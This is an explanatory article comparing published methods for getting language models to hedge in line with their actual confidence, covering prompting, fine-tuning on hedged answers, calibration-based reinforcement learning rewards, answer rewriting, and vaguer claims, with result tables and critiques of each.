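Prompting is the easiest option because it leaves the model unchanged. For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message. The prompts drew on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Some told the model that it had a good sense of its uncertainty, and the most successful kind added examples of hedges.

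These are the faithfulness scores (cMFG) for four models on PopQA's questions about obscure facts:

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Self-knowledge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

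Liu and colleagues call the self-knowledge part crucial, but either part alone produced at least half of the gain. When people compared answers, they preferred the ones from the new prompts to the ones from a simple request 83% of the time.

A model could also get 0.75, the best score in the table, by writing "it's about even" in every answer, so the prompts may have worked partly by making the models more cautious about everything. Liu and Cohan found some support for this when they tried a prompt of this kind on four models. In all four, the confidence levels behind the model's markers moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical spread fell from 29% of the average to 13%, so a reader would learn less from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

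Gani and colleagues tested similar prompts on reasoning models. Accuracy rose, but average faithfulness hardly changed, whichever of three confidence estimates they used. They scored the models' reasoning steps, so the prompts might still improve faithfulness in the final answers that users read.

### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can make hedging the default, so users don't have to ask for it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Suppose a model names Lisbon in eight of ten answers, Porto in one and Madrid in one. The procedure has five steps:

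1. Ask the model each question ten times and keep all the answers.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. For a Lisbon answer, that is seven out of nine, or 78%.
3. Find the matching hedge on a nine-step scale based on Vogel and colleagues' survey averages. For 78%, it is "quite likely".
4. Have another model work the hedge into the sentence, or simply add "It is quite likely" at the end.
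5. Fine-tune the original model on all ten hedged answers.

Keeping the Porto and Madrid answers matters because training only on the Lisbon answers would teach the model to be more confident in Lisbon than it was. After training, the model can hedge in a single run. Eikema and colleagues used 5,654 PopQA questions. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training a model took about two and a half hours on one high-end chip.

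The method raised the faithfulness score of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions (0.76 and 0.77). Building the hedge into the sentence worked better than adding it at the end.

This model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above what it would earn by always saying "it's about even." It did use all nine hedges, but very unevenly. "Impossible" appeared in 34% of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" in another 20%.

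In one example, the model was asked who directed a film and replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This tells the user who probably didn't direct the film, not who did. The problem comes from the scale, which rates each answer by its support from the other nine. When all ten answers differ, each gets the label "impossible", even though the model has just given it. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm very unsure" would express the same doubt and still answer the question.

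The scoring also hides some of the harm. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, but the test counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it. "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as right for a film he directed.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in a similar way. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, sorted the questions into five levels of uncertainty, and trained the model on sentences that GPT-5 and three other models had written at the matching level. Each question had 40 differently worded sentences, which should help prevent stock phrases.

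| Method | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, NQ-Open | ECE, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary prompt | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Before training, told to hedge | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| After training, ordinary prompt | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The trained model's wording separated right answers from wrong ones on NQ-Open as well as repeated sampling did, with a fraction of the computation. None of the training questions came from NQ-Open. On new SimpleQA questions, the gain was small, and telling the untrained model to hedge worked better. Some of the improvement may come from refusals, which the training sentences included.

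The training sentences also contained the correct answers instead of the model's own. If Qwen3-8B was split between Lisbon and Porto but the answer was Madrid, it would learn to write something like "possibly Madrid". This teaches it to name a city it had no reason to name, with a hedge that describes its doubt about Lisbon and Porto. Eikema and colleagues avoid this mismatch by hedging the model's own answers. Tao and colleagues don't include the trained model's accuracy in their main results, so it isn't clear whether the mismatch did harm.

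### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. To get honest confidence this way, developers need a reward that the model can't increase by exaggerating. A squared penalty works. Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer that has a probability p of being right. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is:

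p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The squaring is essential. If p is 70% and the penalty is just the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, an honest 70% receives an average penalty of 0.42, while an exaggerated 100% receives only 0.30. With squaring, the average penalty for the honest answer falls to 0.21, and the penalty for the exaggerated one stays at 0.30.

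Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this penalty, known as the Brier score, with the usual point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as p, it earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing on average if the model states its confidence as 10%. Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, the model would earn just as much for that guess if it sounded certain.

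### Training against a simulated reader

The squared penalty needs a number, which a word like "probably" doesn't supply. Two methods from 2024 addressed this by adding a model to simulate a reader or listener. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues fine-tuned a model on texts with hedges, then used reinforcement learning to reward texts that a simulated reader could use to give well-calibrated answers to related questions. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a simulated listener accept or reject each answer, and trained the answering model to prefer correct answers that the listener accepted and incorrect answers that it rejected.

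Training with a simulated reader scores a hedge by its effect on that reader, which is close to what a user needs. But it depends on the simulated reader behaving like a person. A language model playing the reader might accept "perhaps Paris" because it would give the same answer itself. The model in training would then learn little about how strong "perhaps" is.

### Numbers first, hedges afterwards

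Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, split the problem into two stages. They first train a model to put an accurate confidence score on each sentence. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaces the scores with hedges from a prepared list and adjusts the wording to the audience. They separate the stages partly because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few phrasings.

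In the first stage, the model writes several answers to each question, and how much they agree is used as the estimate of its confidence. The reward is higher when the confidence scores it states match this estimate. The reward also depends on accuracy, calibration against the correct answers, and keeping to the format.

The new element is a test of self-knowledge. The model predicts what share of its sentences have well-matched scores, and the researchers compare the prediction with the actual share:

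Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

They multiply an answer's credit for faithfulness by 1 + Z if the answer is more faithful than the group's average. A model that predicts 90% when the actual share is 60% has a Z of 0.91, so even this rather poor prediction nearly doubles the credit. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving faithful answers more weight, whether or not the model predicts well.

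They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten question sets, including maths and science:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-knowledge test | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
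| Reinforcement learning with the test | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The trained models kept their advantage on every question set, and rewriting their answers reduced it very little. On PopQA, the stated scores followed the models' confidence at both low and high levels, which using the same hedge in every answer could not achieve. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability.

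The original Llama model's ten scores all match the best-prompt scores in *MetaFaith*, although the 2026 study reports using a revised measure. The 0.60 may therefore be on the old measure, so the rows for the other methods are a safer comparison.

The paper's largest gain over standard reinforcement learning, 63%, was for Qwen3-8B. The gain for Llama was 9%. The choice of training questions also mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues used the questions on which the model rated its own hedging best and worst. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 23%.

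Both small models were more faithful than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even when the larger models were given a *MetaFaith* prompt. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78% of the questions right, so its answers would still be more useful to most readers.

### When truth and confidence pull apart

A reward for calibration and a reward for faithfulness can conflict. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, but answers like this are right only half the time. A squared penalty based on correctness pushes its stated confidence towards 50%, and one based on how often it repeats the answer pushes it towards 90%. If the two penalties have equal weight, their total is lowest at 70%, which matches neither the model's accuracy nor its consistency.

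Training can also remove the conflict by changing the answers. If training led the model to give that answer only half the time, 50% would satisfy both rewards.

Liu and colleagues found that the two goals don't always trade off. They used the Brier score to compare each model's agreement across runs with the correctness of its answers. A lower score means the model's own confidence is a better guide to whether its answers are correct. Adding the self-knowledge test made Llama more faithful but worsened its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. For Qwen3-8B, the test improved both faithfulness and the Brier score, which fell from 0.26 to 0.19.

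Eikema and colleagues think earlier training should make a model's beliefs accurate, and fine-tuning for hedges should only teach the model to report those beliefs. This fine-tuning needs no answer key and teaches the model no new facts. They acknowledge the drawback that a model confident in a wrong answer will still state it confidently.

### Correcting the hedges in a finished answer

Yeh and colleagues edit a model's answers without changing the model. Their method, retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, starts with an estimate of confidence, which can come from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers. It then adjusts the estimate using a correction learned from questions with known answers. Finally, it looks up hedges that readers would take to mean roughly the corrected level of confidence, and another model rewrites the answer using those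 hedges.

The correction is a standard technique called Platt scaling. It works on the log-odds of the confidence level, ln(confidence ÷ (1 − confidence)):

corrected log-odds = w × original log-odds + b

Suppose readers think the invented model's plain answers are 95% likely to be correct and its hedged ones 50%, when they are actually correct 70% and 40% of the time. Setting w to 0.43 and b to −0.41 converts the readers' estimates to almost exactly the true rates. After rewriting, the plain answers might use "likely" and the hedged ones "possibly", and the expected calibration error would fall from 0.22 to nearly zero.

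But AUROC would stay at 0.60, because the correction can't separate two answers that started with the same confidence. It would add "likely" to the 24 wrong answers that had no hedge, and also to the 56 right ones. If a model never hedges, a correction based on its wording would give every answer the same phrase. Agreement among repeated answers is a better starting point, although it requires several runs for each question.

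Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three question sets. On the kinds of question used to learn the correction, calibration improved by up to 58% and what they call "faithfulness" by up to 66%. Faithfulness here measures how little the correct answer would surprise a reader who believed the model's wording. This compares the hedges with the correct answers, so the 66% gain doesn't show that the hedges moved closer to the model's own confidence.

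### Claiming less

Instead of hedging an uncertain date such as "in 1893", a model can write "in the 1890s". In linguists' terms, this replaces a shield with an approximator. Suppose a model is asked 100 times when a bridge opened and answers 1893 in 40 runs, 1894 in 25, 1891 in 20 and 1912 in 15. Then 40% of the answers match "in 1893" and 85% match "in the 1890s".

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme automate this in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They collect 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and group those with the same meaning. They start with the most common group and add the groups closest to it in meaning, rather than the next most common. GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the chosen groups and excludes the rest. If the top answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to summarise than "2016 or 2020".

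They then use questions with known answers to work out how much support a claim needs to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. This gives a statistical guarantee on average over similar questions, but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong, and then gave a vaguer answer, a cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, which was also wrong. Dropping "central or eastern" made the claim true. In another example, the model wrongly named Los Angeles as the largest American city, and the answer became "a coastal city". That is true of New York, but of little use to someone asking which city is the largest.

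Jiang and colleagues report that a small model overtook GPT-4o on SimpleQA by giving vaguer answers. GPT-4o had to give the specific answer, so the result mostly shows that vague claims are easier to get right. The answers carried steadily less information as they became more reliable, by the researchers' own measure. A fairer comparison is between giving vaguer answers and refusing to answer the questions the model is least certain about. On SimpleQA, vaguer answers improved accuracy far more.

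Sampling 100 answers for every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a small model on 3,770 of the rewrites to produce them in one step. This model made the claims in biographies more accurate too, although its training examples came from trivia questions. A chatbot could combine the two approaches and write "in the 1890s, probably 1893", which gives the reader both the safe claim and the best guess.

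### Choosing a method

| Method | What it tries to match | Effect on accuracy | On new kinds of question | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaFaith* prompts | Model's confidence | Fell by 3 to 4 points for two small models | Helped on many question sets, but not in reasoning models' working | Individual hedges became less distinct |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Model's confidence | Small loss on trivia, but 17 points for Qwen3-8B across ten sets | Faithfulness held up on other trivia | Repeats "It is … that" |
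| Tao and colleagues' fine-tuning | Model's confidence | Not in the main results | Larger gain on the unfamiliar set | Trained on varied sentences |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | Mainly the model's confidence, partly truth | Rose | Held up on all ten sets | Varied, and adjustable to the audience |
| Retrieval-augmented calibration | Truth | Rewriting should leave the answer alone | Main gains are on familiar kinds | Draws on a collection of hedges |
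| Conformal linguistic calibration | Truth | Rises as claims get vaguer | Trained rewriter worked on biographies | Usually needs no hedge |

The choice of method depends partly on access to the model. Someone using a commercial chatbot can change only the prompt. A company that builds on such a model can also rewrite its answers before users see them, but it can do the fine-tuning described here only if it can adjust the model's parameters.

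How a developer can correct a model's hedges also depends on whether they have questions with known answers from the field where people will use the model. A hospital could check a chatbot's answers about drug doses against its own guidelines, then adjust the hedges to match how often the answers were right. Without such questions, a developer would have to rely on the model's own confidence or on a correction learned from other questions.
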